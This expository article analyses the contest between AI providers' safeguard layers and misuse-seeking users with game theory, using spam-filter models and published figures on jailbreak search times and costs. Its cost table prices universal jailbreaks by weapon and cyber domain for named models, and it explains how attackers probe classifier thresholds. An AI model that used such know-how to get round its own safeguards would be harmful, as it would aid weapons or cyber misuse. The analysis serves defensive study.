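# Equilibria between AI safeguards and users who seek misuse

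## Safeguards, misuse-seeking users and the idea of an equilibrium

Companies that offer AI systems to the public forbid some uses of them, such as getting help to build weapons or break into computer networks, and enforce these rules with protective measures called safeguard layers. Misuse-seeking users try to get the forbidden help anyway by rewording requests, opening new accounts or buying known tricks. They change their methods when attempts fail, and the provider changes its safeguards in response to the successful attempts it detects. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Its central concept, equilibrium, can help analyze where these adjustments lead.

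### The path of a request through the safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete set of safeguard layers for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The authors picked layers that they expected leading AI companies to use. The paper considers novice users, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and defines an "attempt" as more than two weeks of work towards a large-scale harm.

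Account and access checks come before any request. The developer in the example uses know-your-customer checks, which tie an account to a real identity, so a banned novice has trouble opening another account and draws suspicion by trying. Real practice varies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' documentation, lists such checks among the practices that OpenAI recommends but its platform does not enforce. The survey also notes that much else in this area is unpublished. At the strict end, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

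Next, an input classifier, which is a separate model, scores the request's text for signs of forbidden purposes. Fortune (2025) likens classifiers to extra security gates in front of the main model. In the example, the classifier runs on every request, and any request it judges harmful is immediately rejected and logged. Other systems separate scoring from the response. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly released input classifier, lets whoever deploys it decide how to respond: allow the prompt, block it, ask for clarification, log it, or pass it to a larger model or a human reviewer. Anyone modeling the contest should therefore treat both the score threshold and the response as the provider's choices.

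If the request passes the input check, it reaches the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse help with the harm in question. An output classifier then checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) justifies using output checks as well as input checks by noting that some requests look innocent on arrival but later lead to harmful results. Output checks use more computing power and take longer because they must wait for the answer and process more text. Both input and output checks sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content.

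The remaining layers work over days and weeks. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also repairs weaknesses. It pays for reports of successful evasions, and buys them on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. It adds everything it finds to the training data for the assistant and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours.

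OpenAI's actual safeguards for Astra are layered in a similar way: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, later detection and disruption of threats, and a round-the-clock rapid-response team. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judges higher-risk. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of cyber evasion, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers have to deal with the remaining 8.5%, and how much they add depends on whether the same trick defeats several of them at once. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists further places to intervene: rewriting the user's prompt before it reaches the model, steering the model during generation, and revising the answer before it is sent.

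### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes a system give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard for universal jailbreaks, requiring a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that yields the same answer as unrestricted access would.

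Jailbreaks that work for one request differ from those that work for many mainly in how much time they take per request. A user who spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak has spent 100 hours per request if it works for only one, but two hours per request if it works for fifty. The person who finds a jailbreak also need not be the one who does harm, since people with no interest in misuse find jailbreaks and share them.

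Companies are trying to grade these differences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The draft gives each jailbreak zero to three points each for capability gained, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A scope of zero means that the jailbreak serves one action or target and can't be adapted to others, while three means that it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation. Capability gain has the most weight, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer. This compares the jailbreak with what game theory calls an outside option, which is whatever a player can get by leaving the game. For a misuse-seeking user, that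 might be an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) or a less protected provider.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

The players in this game are the provider and its users. A payoff is a number that sums up how good an outcome is for a player, counting both benefits and drawbacks. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might face. A provider's strategy could be to block any request that scores above 0.9, suspend an account after three blocks, and repair each discovered weakness within a day. A user's strategy could be to try two rewordings and give up after a warning. A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for each player, such as the two above.

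A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the provider never reviews flagged accounts, a misuse-seeking user may do best to keep trying from the same account. In an invented example, the forbidden help is worth 10 to a user, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and the effort and risk of attempting subtract 2. The expected payoff of an attempt is then 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1. Refraining has a payoff of 0, so it is the best response. The user is deterred, meaning that attempting misuse has a lower expected payoff than refraining. If a new jailbreak raises the chance of success to 0.3, the expected payoff of an attempt becomes 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, and refraining is no longer the best response.

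A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, in what Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, call a "remarkable one-page" article. In the contest over safeguards, it is a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan while the other's stayed the same, whether the provider changed the amount of protection or the users changed the number of attempts. One can test a proposed equilibrium by holding each side's plan fixed in turn and looking for a better plan for the other side. If either side has one, the pair is not an equilibrium.

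Often no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the provider reviews every flagged account, users may stop attempting misuse. The reviews then catch nobody, so the provider would save money by ending them, but once it does, misuse becomes worth attempting again. The equilibrium then involves a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with set probabilities. For example, a provider might send a random fifth of flagged accounts to human review, so that no user can be sure of escaping it.

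The probabilities in a mixed strategy can describe a population of users instead of one user choosing at random. In this second reading, which Nash offered, each position in the game belongs to a large population, and each probability is the share of that population that takes a given action. If 5% of misuse-seeking users make an attempt in a given week, the group behaves like a single player who attempts with probability 0.05, even if each member has firmly decided whether to try. Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. A game can have several equilibria, and the theorem leaves open how players would reach one.

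In the discussion so far, neither side has moved first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses the best response. A provider that announces a review policy and keeps to it is a leader, and a user who studies the policy before deciding whether to attempt misuse is a follower. A visible commitment can help the provider by deterring users before they try. How well this model fits depends on how much users can observe. *Beyond Training* records that Google publishes its usage policies but not its classifier thresholds. OpenAI released a set of safety classifiers in 2025 along with their weights, the internal settings of the models. The AI safety researcher David Krueger told Fortune that this can help attackers as well as defenders.

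### What "stable" claims

In game theory, an equilibrium is stable in the sense that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* uses the usual term for this, "self-enforcing". Nobody has to police the outcome, because each side is already doing as well as it can given the other's strategy.

Misuse can continue at an equilibrium, and some usually will if stopping the last attempt would leave the provider worse off than allowing it. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. Many games have equilibria where every player would prefer some other outcome that none of them can reach alone. The harm from misuse also falls largely on people outside the game, whose losses affect the equilibrium only as far as the provider takes them into account.

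Prompts and filters can also keep changing in equilibrium, because a strategy is a plan, and following the same plan can mean acting differently each day. The developer in the example safety case updates its models every 24 hours, and a user may try a new wording every day. If "repair within a day" and "try new wordings until a warning arrives" are best responses to each other, the two sides are in equilibrium even when every filter and every prompt differs from the day before.

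An ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains a player could make by changing strategy alone. A hundred users who pool their discoveries might all gain even if none of them could gain individually. A modeller who expects jailbreaks to circulate therefore has to include that sharing in the game.

### Why the contest is only partly adversarial

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Safeguards don't fit this model, because the provider and misuse-seeking users can both end up worse off. If the provider shuts the service down, misuse through it ends, but the provider loses its revenue, and misuse-seeking users who also relied on the service for ordinary work can no longer use it for that. Both sides are then worse off if the lost business outweighs the harm avoided.

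The provider has mixed motives. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, but tries not to give attackers the same abilities. The company also acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intends, and that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The provider thus knowingly accepts some over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, but would like to reduce it. Sometimes it can do so without helping attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra both handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. This is the company's own assessment, but the two improvements are compatible, and a more accurate safeguard benefits almost everyone.

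Most users are presumably benign, though OpenAI's two posts on Astra don't give the proportion. In game theory, whether a user is benign or misuse-seeking is the user's type, a private characteristic that the user knows and the provider has to guess. Suppose that one account in a thousand is misuse-seeking, and that a classifier flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags 90 of the 100 misuse-seeking ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. A provider that banned every flagged account would therefore ban about eleven benign accounts for each misuse-seeking one.

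Misuse-seeking users also differ in how much they would lose from a ban. The threat of a ban can influence someone who also uses the account for a job or a degree, but it has much less effect on someone who opened the account for a single harmful purpose and would face only the trouble of opening another.

### Equilibrium, steady level and lull

Readers of charts and reports on misuse can easily mistake a flat line for an equilibrium. This could happen with the example safety case, in which Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment where novices begin harmful projects at random times. Risk per unit of time starts low, because few projects have had time to make progress, then rises and levels off. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. Risk climbs again and flattens at what the authors call "a new equilibrium".

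Nobody in that simulation chooses a best response. The simulation assumes a number of attempts per year, and it assumes that the released jailbreak changes neither their rate nor their spacing. Attempts begin at a constant rate and have a typical length, so after a while about as many end as begin and the curve flattens, as the number of patients in a hospital does. This steady level would be a Nash equilibrium only if, in addition, no user would do better by starting or dropping an attempt and the developer had no better policy. The distinction affects the safety case. In the simulated run, risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, comfortably longer than the one month the developer allows itself to respond. If news of a working jailbreak drew in more users, as the arithmetic of best responses suggests it might, risk would cross the threshold sooner.

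It is also a mistake to assume that an equilibrium must look steady. When a provider releases a more capable model, the forbidden help may become more valuable and the protection stronger within the same week. Each side's best response then changes, and the number of attempts can jump even if both sides adapt immediately and without error.

A drop in successful misuse can also be temporary. After a provider fixes a popular jailbreak, successful misuse may stay low for two weeks while users search for another way in. Displacement, the movement of misuse to another system, looks the same in one provider's records. Tests against old attacks can't distinguish between the two, because they show only that those attacks now fail. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra, but it also commissions new rounds of attack, which are a better guide to how long a lull might last.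 Even a long record may cover only one part of a cycle in which attempts and protection rise and fall in turn. To call the lull an equilibrium, one would need to estimate what a user would gain from one more attempt and what the provider would save by reviewing one fewer account.

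## Setting out the players, their moves and what each can see

A best response depends on who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when acting, and who moves first. Published models make different assumptions about these, which is partly why they reach different answers. Several come from research on email spam, where filters and spammers were adapting to each other long before AI assistants had classifiers.

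### Who plays

The smallest model has one provider and one attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam this way, with one player building a filter and the other altering spam to get past it, while legitimate mail arrives unaltered. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) merges all senders, honest and abusive, into a single player and leaves out any competition among them.

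A single attacker can reasonably represent all misuse-seeking users if they share their methods so freely that they all know the same ones. This simplification fails when some users want the forbidden help much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine users value the help at 5 and a tenth values it at 50, and that an attempt takes effort worth 1 and succeeds with probability 0.1. The nine each expect 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 from an attempt and refrain. The tenth expects 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 and goes ahead. A single attacker with the average value of 9.5 would expect −0.05 and refrain, so the one-attacker model predicts that misuse stops even though the most determined user is still trying.

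Benign users don't plan around the safeguards, but they belong in the model because a large part of the downside of safeguards is that they block these users' requests. Good-faith researchers, who look for jailbreaks in order to report them, do plan, since they decide which systems are worth examining. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model such researchers alongside malicious hackers. In most of their paper a person's type is fixed, but in an alternative version anyone who finds a weakness compares the rewards for reporting and exploiting it, taking conscience into account, and chooses the larger. One hacker they quote, who now leans towards reporting, recalled that ten or fifteen years earlier "I would've taken every dollar I could get". If people's types depend on the rewards in this way, a higher bounty turns some would-be attackers into researchers.

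A model can represent rival providers as a fixed payoff the user gets by leaving, or as players who set their own safeguards. A fixed payoff is enough to predict when a misuse-seeking user will leave one provider. It can't show whether misuse falls overall, because the model doesn't track users after they leave, and it omits the possibility that rivals tighten their safeguards when displaced users arrive.

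### What each side can do and see

The provider sets classifier thresholds and decides how many accounts to monitor and how fast to fix known weaknesses. The user decides how much effort to put into each attempt, how many failures to tolerate, and when to go elsewhere. A user can reword a request in seconds, whereas a provider may need a day to retrain a classifier and months to hire reviewers. A modeller can usually hold the slow choices fixed while solving for the quick ones, then check whether the slow choices were sensible.

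The provider sees requests, answers and account records, but not users' types. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian game, in which the provider knows only how common each type is. Its best response depends on the share of misuse-seeking users among people who send a given kind of request.

Users see refusals, warnings and published policies, but not silent flags or score thresholds. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) separates white-box attackers, who know a model's design, training method and parameters, from black-box attackers, who don't. An adaptive black-box attacker can still send queries and use the answers to train a local copy to practise on. Users therefore learn more as they make more attempts, and a provider that suspends accounts early limits what they learn as well as what they get. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it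 unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that attackers know the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to evade it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of a message.

### Two utility functions for a filter and its adversary

Dalvi and colleagues wrote out what each side in the spam contest is trying to maximize. With the notation slightly simplified, the filter's expected utility is

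U_C = Σ P(x, y) · [ u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x) ]

and the adversary's is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [ u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ].

Here x is a message and y is its true class, malicious or innocent. A(x) is the message after the adversary has altered it, and C(A(x)) is the class the filter assigns to the altered message. P(x, y) is how often a message x of class y occurs, so each sum is an average over all mail. The terms u_C and u_A are the payoffs to the filter and the adversary, which depend on the assigned class and the true class. V(x) is the amount deducted from the filter's payoff for measuring the message's features, and W(x, A(x)) is the amount deducted from the adversary's payoff for altering the message.

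The functions carry over to an AI assistant quite well. A(x) becomes the reworded request. W covers the user's time and any loss in the answer's usefulness, just as a spammer gains nothing from an email too garbled to sell the product. V could be the computing power an output classifier uses or the wages of human reviewers. Over-refusal is a negative payoff in u_C for blocking something innocent, and a ban can be a negative payoff in u_A for getting caught.

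In the experiments, the adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got through. In one scenario it could only add words, losing 1 point for each, so it would add up to 20 words. The filter gained 1 point for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the adversary had added words. A filter that anticipated the alterations missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

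The order of moves makes the filter look better than it should. The filter is first built as if there were no adversary. The adversary then makes its best response to that filter, and the filter is adjusted to the altered mail. Each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs, but the adversary assumes that the filter will not change. The filter therefore moves last after one round of adaptation, and the result is not an equilibrium, since the adversary might well want to change again.

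Dalvi and colleagues chose not to base their analysis on equilibrium. They proved that one exists in a special case, where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but the number of possible filters grows so quickly with the number of features that computing equilibria is generally infeasible. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume that an opponent plays optimally.

When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding scenario, play never settled, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. The adversary added words typical of legitimate mail. The filter learned that these words now appeared in spam, so the adversary dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The cycle depends on each side reacting only to the last round. A filter that used data from more rounds, or randomized its responses, might have broken it.

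### Letting the provider move first

In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the learner, who trains the filter, moves first by choosing the filter's parameters, w. The senders see w and alter their messages in response. The learner minimizes a weighted sum of its classification errors on the altered messages, plus a penalty for an overly complex filter. The senders minimize their own weighted sum of losses from the filter's classifications, plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the original and altered messages. Both sums weight each message separately, so a provider can count a blocked business email as far worse than an advertisement that gets through.

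Writing R(w) for the set of alterations that cost the senders least once they have seen w, the learner's choice is

w* ∈ argmin_w max_{D ∈ R(w)} cost(w, D).

In words, the learner works out how the senders would respond to each possible filter, then picks the filter that leaves it with the lowest cost after that response. The "max" means that if several responses suit the senders equally well, the learner plans for the one that gives it the highest cost.

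A Stackelberg equilibrium, unlike one round of adaptation, doesn't assume that the adversary expects an unaware filter. It also makes the follower's problem simple, since the senders know the filter and needn't guess. The learner's problem is harder, because each candidate filter requires solving the senders' problem too. Even when every cost and constraint is linear, this kind of two-level problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Brückner and Scheffer made it manageable by assuming that the senders' losses are smooth and convex and that senders can shift a message's features in any direction. Jailbreak attempts are unlikely to fit those assumptions closely, because small changes in wording can change an answer abruptly.

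They also did not treat the game as zero-sum, because a provider that prepares for an attacker trying to do as much damage as possible may block more than it needs to.

### A conversation as a game tree

In both spam models, the attacker sends a message and the filter passes or blocks it. But a user of an AI assistant can see the answer, learn from it and try again in the same conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models this as an extensive-form game, a tree whose branches are the possible moves at each turn. The attacker opens with a request. The defender accepts it, rejects it or redirects the conversation towards something safer, and the attacker sees the response before choosing the next request. The conversation ends safely, in a block or in a jailbreak. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender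 −1, and the other two endings give each side 0.

Both players see the whole conversation, so one can solve the game by working backwards. The better move at the last turn is obvious, and at each earlier turn both players can predict what will follow. Han and Zhu call the result a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. At every point in every possible conversation, including points that sensible players would never reach, the defender picks the response that is best for it, given that the attacker will then make its own best reply. In practice, there are too many possible prompts to solve the full game tree.

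The tree shows how a response that looks safe can do harm later, which one-shot models can't represent. Redirecting a suspicious request avoids an immediate jailbreak but keeps the conversation open and gives the attacker new material to build on.

A provider would need to change these payoffs before using them, though. The defender loses nothing by blocking, so a defender that rejects every request gets 0, the best score available, and has no reason to do anything else. The payoffs need to include benign users' losses. Suppose that the provider loses 0.3 by rejecting a borderline request, because the user may well be benign, 0.1 by redirecting it, and 1 from a jailbreak. If 30% of redirected conversations end in a jailbreak, the average loss from redirecting is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the provider should reject. If better checks later in the conversation bring that rate down to 10%, the average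 loss falls to 0.2, and the provider should redirect.

Subgame perfection also rules out threats that the provider would not want to carry out. If banning a paying customer would lose more revenue than the prevented harm is worth, the provider in this model won't ban, and a user who reasons backwards from the end of the game knows this. The model is therefore a poor guide to policies that depend on the provider committing itself in advance. It also leaves out everything hidden from either side, such as the user's type and the provider's silent flags.

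### Whether secrecy about safeguards helps

Security specialists have long distrusted reliance on secrecy, though a provider might want to show users as little as possible if they respond to what they can see. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtained the system. Park and Park set out to test one argument for openness, that secrecy keeps out the people who would report a weakness more than those who would exploit it.

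In this game, people choose which system to examine for weaknesses. Examining a closed system has a positive cost, k, but examining an open one is free. A person's chance of being the first to find a weakness in a system is their skill weight divided by the total skill weight of everyone examining it. On average, finding a weakness first is worth more to attackers than to researchers. A system counts as more secure if a researcher is more likely to find a weakness first and an attacker is less likely to.

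An invented example shows how the sorting works. Two equally skilled people each choose between one open and one closed system. Each is an attacker with probability 0.2 and otherwise a researcher. Finding a weakness first is worth 6 to an attacker and 2 to a researcher, and examining the closed system lowers the payoff by 1. Suppose attackers choose the closed system and researchers the open one. Anyone at the closed system then has a rival there with probability 0.2. Because rivals are equally likely to win, that person finds a weakness first with probability 0.9. The corresponding probability at the open system is 0.6. An attacker expects 6 × 0.9 − 1 = 4.4 from the closed system and 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 from the open one. A researcher expects 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 from the closed system and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from the open one. Neither would gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which only attackers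 examine the closed system.

Secrecy does protect the closed system in this example if it is hard enough to overcome. With k = 4, an attacker alone at the closed system would get 6 − 4 = 2, less than the 3 from sharing the open one, so nobody examines the closed system. Park and Park exclude this case from the two-person game by requiring the attacker's reward to be at least 2k. Secrecy protects less in larger groups because the open system becomes crowded. If ten people of equal skill are all examining the open system, an attacker there expects only 0.6 and would do better to switch to the closed system and get 2.

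The general theorem covers a large and uncertain number of people with varying skill and motivation. In every equilibrium with one open and one closed system, whoever finds a weakness in the open system is more likely to be a researcher than whoever finds one in the closed system. This comparison applies only when someone finds a weakness. The overall chances also favour openness only if enough people are looking. For attackers to be more likely overall to win the closed system, very high motivation must also be rarer among researchers than among attackers by at least some fixed proportion.

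The number of people needed depends heavily on how much attackers and researchers differ. For a population where one person in five is an attacker, Park and Park calculated an upper bound of 6 people when examining closed systems takes few resources, skills are nearly equal, and attackers are on average twice as motivated as researchers. The bound rises to 4,303 when examination takes many resources, skills vary widely, and the two groups are almost equally motivated. Park and Park describe these bounds as very conservative.

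The theorem also requires that at least some researchers can examine open systems without effort or expense. If everyone faces even a little of either, then as the group grows, only the most motivated people examine any system, and the mix of researchers and attackers tends towards the same limit for every system. Park and Park expect openness to keep its advantage in groups of realistic size, but they argue for this without proving it.

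Whether AI safeguards meet these conditions is an open question. Park and Park don't test it, and they discuss AI only as a tool for finding software bugs. The condition on rewards is plausible for the most serious misuse, but many people who find jailbreaks are curious or want recognition, and nobody seems to have measured how their motivation compares with that of attackers. The provider partly controls how freely people can examine its safeguards. In the paper, openness includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports. A provider that publishes its classifier thresholds but bans anyone who tests them is still fairly closed, and the ban probably deters an honest researcher with one account more than an attacker with several.

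A race to be first describes jailbreaks less well than software flaws. A software flaw loses much of its value to the person who finds it if someone else finds and reports it earlier. Two users who seek misuse can use the same jailbreak without interfering with each other, except that the provider becomes more likely to notice. Finding a jailbreak before attackers do helps only if the provider can fix it before much harm occurs, and a reported jailbreak may be one of many variants.

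A provider can also keep details from the public while giving selected researchers free access, which lowers the cost of examining the system for them alone. The theorem leaves this option out because it assumes the same cost for every examiner of a given system. OpenAI's commissioned rounds of attack on Astra work somewhat like this option. The sorting of attackers towards closed systems probably carries over to AI safeguards, but the theorem is weak evidence for publishing everything.

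A provider can also publish its rule for choosing what to review while keeping each random choice secret. Suppose it can review accounts used in the morning or in the evening, but not both. If it announces morning reviews, attackers can avoid review by working in the evening. If it announces that it will toss a coin each day but keeps the result secret, each attempt still has a one-in-two chance of review, even when users know the policy. This resembles Kerckhoffs's advice, with the coin toss in place of the cipher key.

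### Choosing between Nash and Stackelberg

The choice between the two models depends on whether the provider can commit to a safeguard and whether users can observe that commitment before they act. If both are true, a Stackelberg model with the provider as leader fits. If users can't observe the safeguard, it can't influence their choices in advance, so a Nash model of simultaneous moves is a better starting point.

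Commitment means keeping to a plan even when breaking it would bring a better result. A provider is committed if its software suspends every account after three blocked requests, but not if it has a written policy that staff waive for large customers. Users can observe an unpublished threshold by probing it. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider it usually too pessimistic to assume full disclosure, since email providers and credit card companies don't document their defences in full. They recommend treating the contest as a simultaneous game played repeatedly if the provider keeps updating its safeguards in response to recent attempts.

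The answers can differ between safeguard layers of the same system:

| Safeguard | Can the provider commit? | Can users observe it first? | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, automatic suspension rule | Yes | Yes | Stackelberg |
| Secret threshold, with early suspension for probing | Yes | Barely | Nash |
| Secret threshold, with unlimited queries | Yes | Yes, by probing | Stackelberg |
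| Unannounced rate of human review | Only with a fixed budget | Very slowly | Nash |
| Classifier retrained daily on new attempts | Only to the schedule | In part | Repeated simultaneous game |

Brückner and colleagues list four conditions under which playing a Nash equilibrium is rational in such games: both sides move simultaneously, each knows the other's costs and available actions, each minimizes its own costs, and there is only one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because if the provider follows one equilibrium while users follow another, both may do arbitrarily badly. It is also easy to make mistakes when proving uniqueness. The 2012 paper replaces an earlier uniqueness theorem by two of its authors after the third, Christian Kanzow, found a flaw in the proof.

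When the two questions have no clear answer, the modeller can solve the game both ways. If the same threshold or review rate is best both times, the provider can adopt it without determining what users know. If the results differ, it's worth finding out how many queries a user needs to locate the threshold, and setting the suspension rule to trigger before that number.

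## Estimating what each side gains and loses

Choosing between a Nash and a Stackelberg model settles the order of moves, but either one still needs payoffs. In the invented examples so far, a modest change in the chance of success turned a deterred user into an active one, so accurate estimates matter. Researchers have measured the time and money it takes to find a jailbreak and what some safeguards cost to run. They know much less about what misuse is worth to the people who seek it, or how much harm it does.

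### The misuse-seeking user's payoff

The earlier examples weighed the expected value of the help against the effort and risk of an attempt. A fuller version of the user's gain also includes the quality of the answer and the outside option:

G = p·k·v − s − q·L − o.

Here v is what the forbidden help would be worth if the model gave it freely, and k is the share of that value that remains after a jailbreak, since a jailbroken model may give worse answers. p is the probability of finding a working jailbreak, and s is the time and money spent looking for one. q is the probability of getting caught, and L is the resulting loss. o is the value of the outside option minus the effort and expense of using it. The user attempts misuse when G is positive.

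Subtracting all of o assumes that an attempt uses up the time or money the user would need for the alternative. Often the user can try here first and go elsewhere after failing. The gain is then

G = p·(k·v − o) − s − q·L,

because the user gives up the alternative only after succeeding. Suppose that v = 10, k = 0.9, p = 0.5, s = 1, q·L = 0.5 and o = 4. The first formula gives 4.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 4 = −1, so the user refrains. The second gives 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1, so the same user goes ahead. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a failed attempt closes off the alternative.

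v is the hardest term to observe because it depends on what the user plans to do. A modeller can avoid guessing it by solving for the break-even value, the v at which G is zero, and estimating how many users are likely to have a higher v. In this example, the break-even value is about 12.2 with the first formula and 7.8 with the second.

### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Some jailbreaks distort a request so much that the model answers it badly. If the loss of quality were large, even a successful jailbreak might not be worth the effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on multiple-choice science questions with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as it could.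 If the scores are a fair guide to usefulness, k is about 0.67 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.92 for Opus 4.6.

Older results looked better for defenders. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreaks on the earlier Claude Opus 4. The model's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first jailbreak left little of the model's ability usable. A provider that counted on such losses would have had to revise its estimate as its models improved. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on these losses in safety cases for the most capable models.

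The value of k also depends on the task. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary trial of an agentic task, where the model carries out a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. A typical user would probably lose more than these figures show, because the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best score.

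A small drop in benchmark accuracy can also greatly reduce the chance of finishing a long project, because errors accumulate. If a project needs ten correct answers and an unprotected model gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, assuming errors are independent. A jailbreak that reduces accuracy by 7.7%, to about 83%, lowers that chance to about 16%. For this project k is therefore about 0.45, unless the user can spot and correct mistakes.

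### How long the search takes

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures s in hours of expert effort. The institute asked its experts to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the first model, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak and took them over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would take far longer, but its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

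The time varies almost as much within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies (2025) put it at about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different providers, it ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single value of s for a model would therefore be wrong for most requests, so a modeller should estimate s separately for each domain.

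Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Each figure is the time one skilled team took to succeed once, so the effect of luck is unknown. The team's methods also improved as defences did, which suggests that the time would have risen more than 40-fold for an attacker whose skills did not improve. But for users who wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak, s may be only the time it takes to find and copy it.

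Later figures come from Anthropic's paid tests of its classifiers, in which participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report that in about 1,736 hours of work on the newest system, participants found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. They found no jailbreak that worked on all eight.

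An estimate of s has to include the time of everyone who searched and found nothing, as well as the 30 hours that the one discovery took. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, the best estimate is one discovery per 1,736 hours, and a user who gives up after 30 hours succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−30/1736), or about 1.7%. But one discovery is very little evidence, and the 95% confidence interval includes averages as low as about 310 hours, which would raise the chance to about 9%. The calculation also shows that p and s aren't separate facts about a safeguard, because the user chooses how long to search and p rises with s.

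### The search priced in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the financial cost of searching for jailbreaks. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak methods on models from four companies. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

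The estimate assumes an attacker who wants to keep spending low and tries the combinations in random order. The attacker first tests each one on eight requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. The rest get a longer test of about a hundred requests, and the search ends when one passes. The expected cost is roughly the price of a request, times the number of requests used on each combination, times the number of combinations the attacker has to try. In the formula, ten variations on one idea count as fewer than ten separate weaknesses.

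| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
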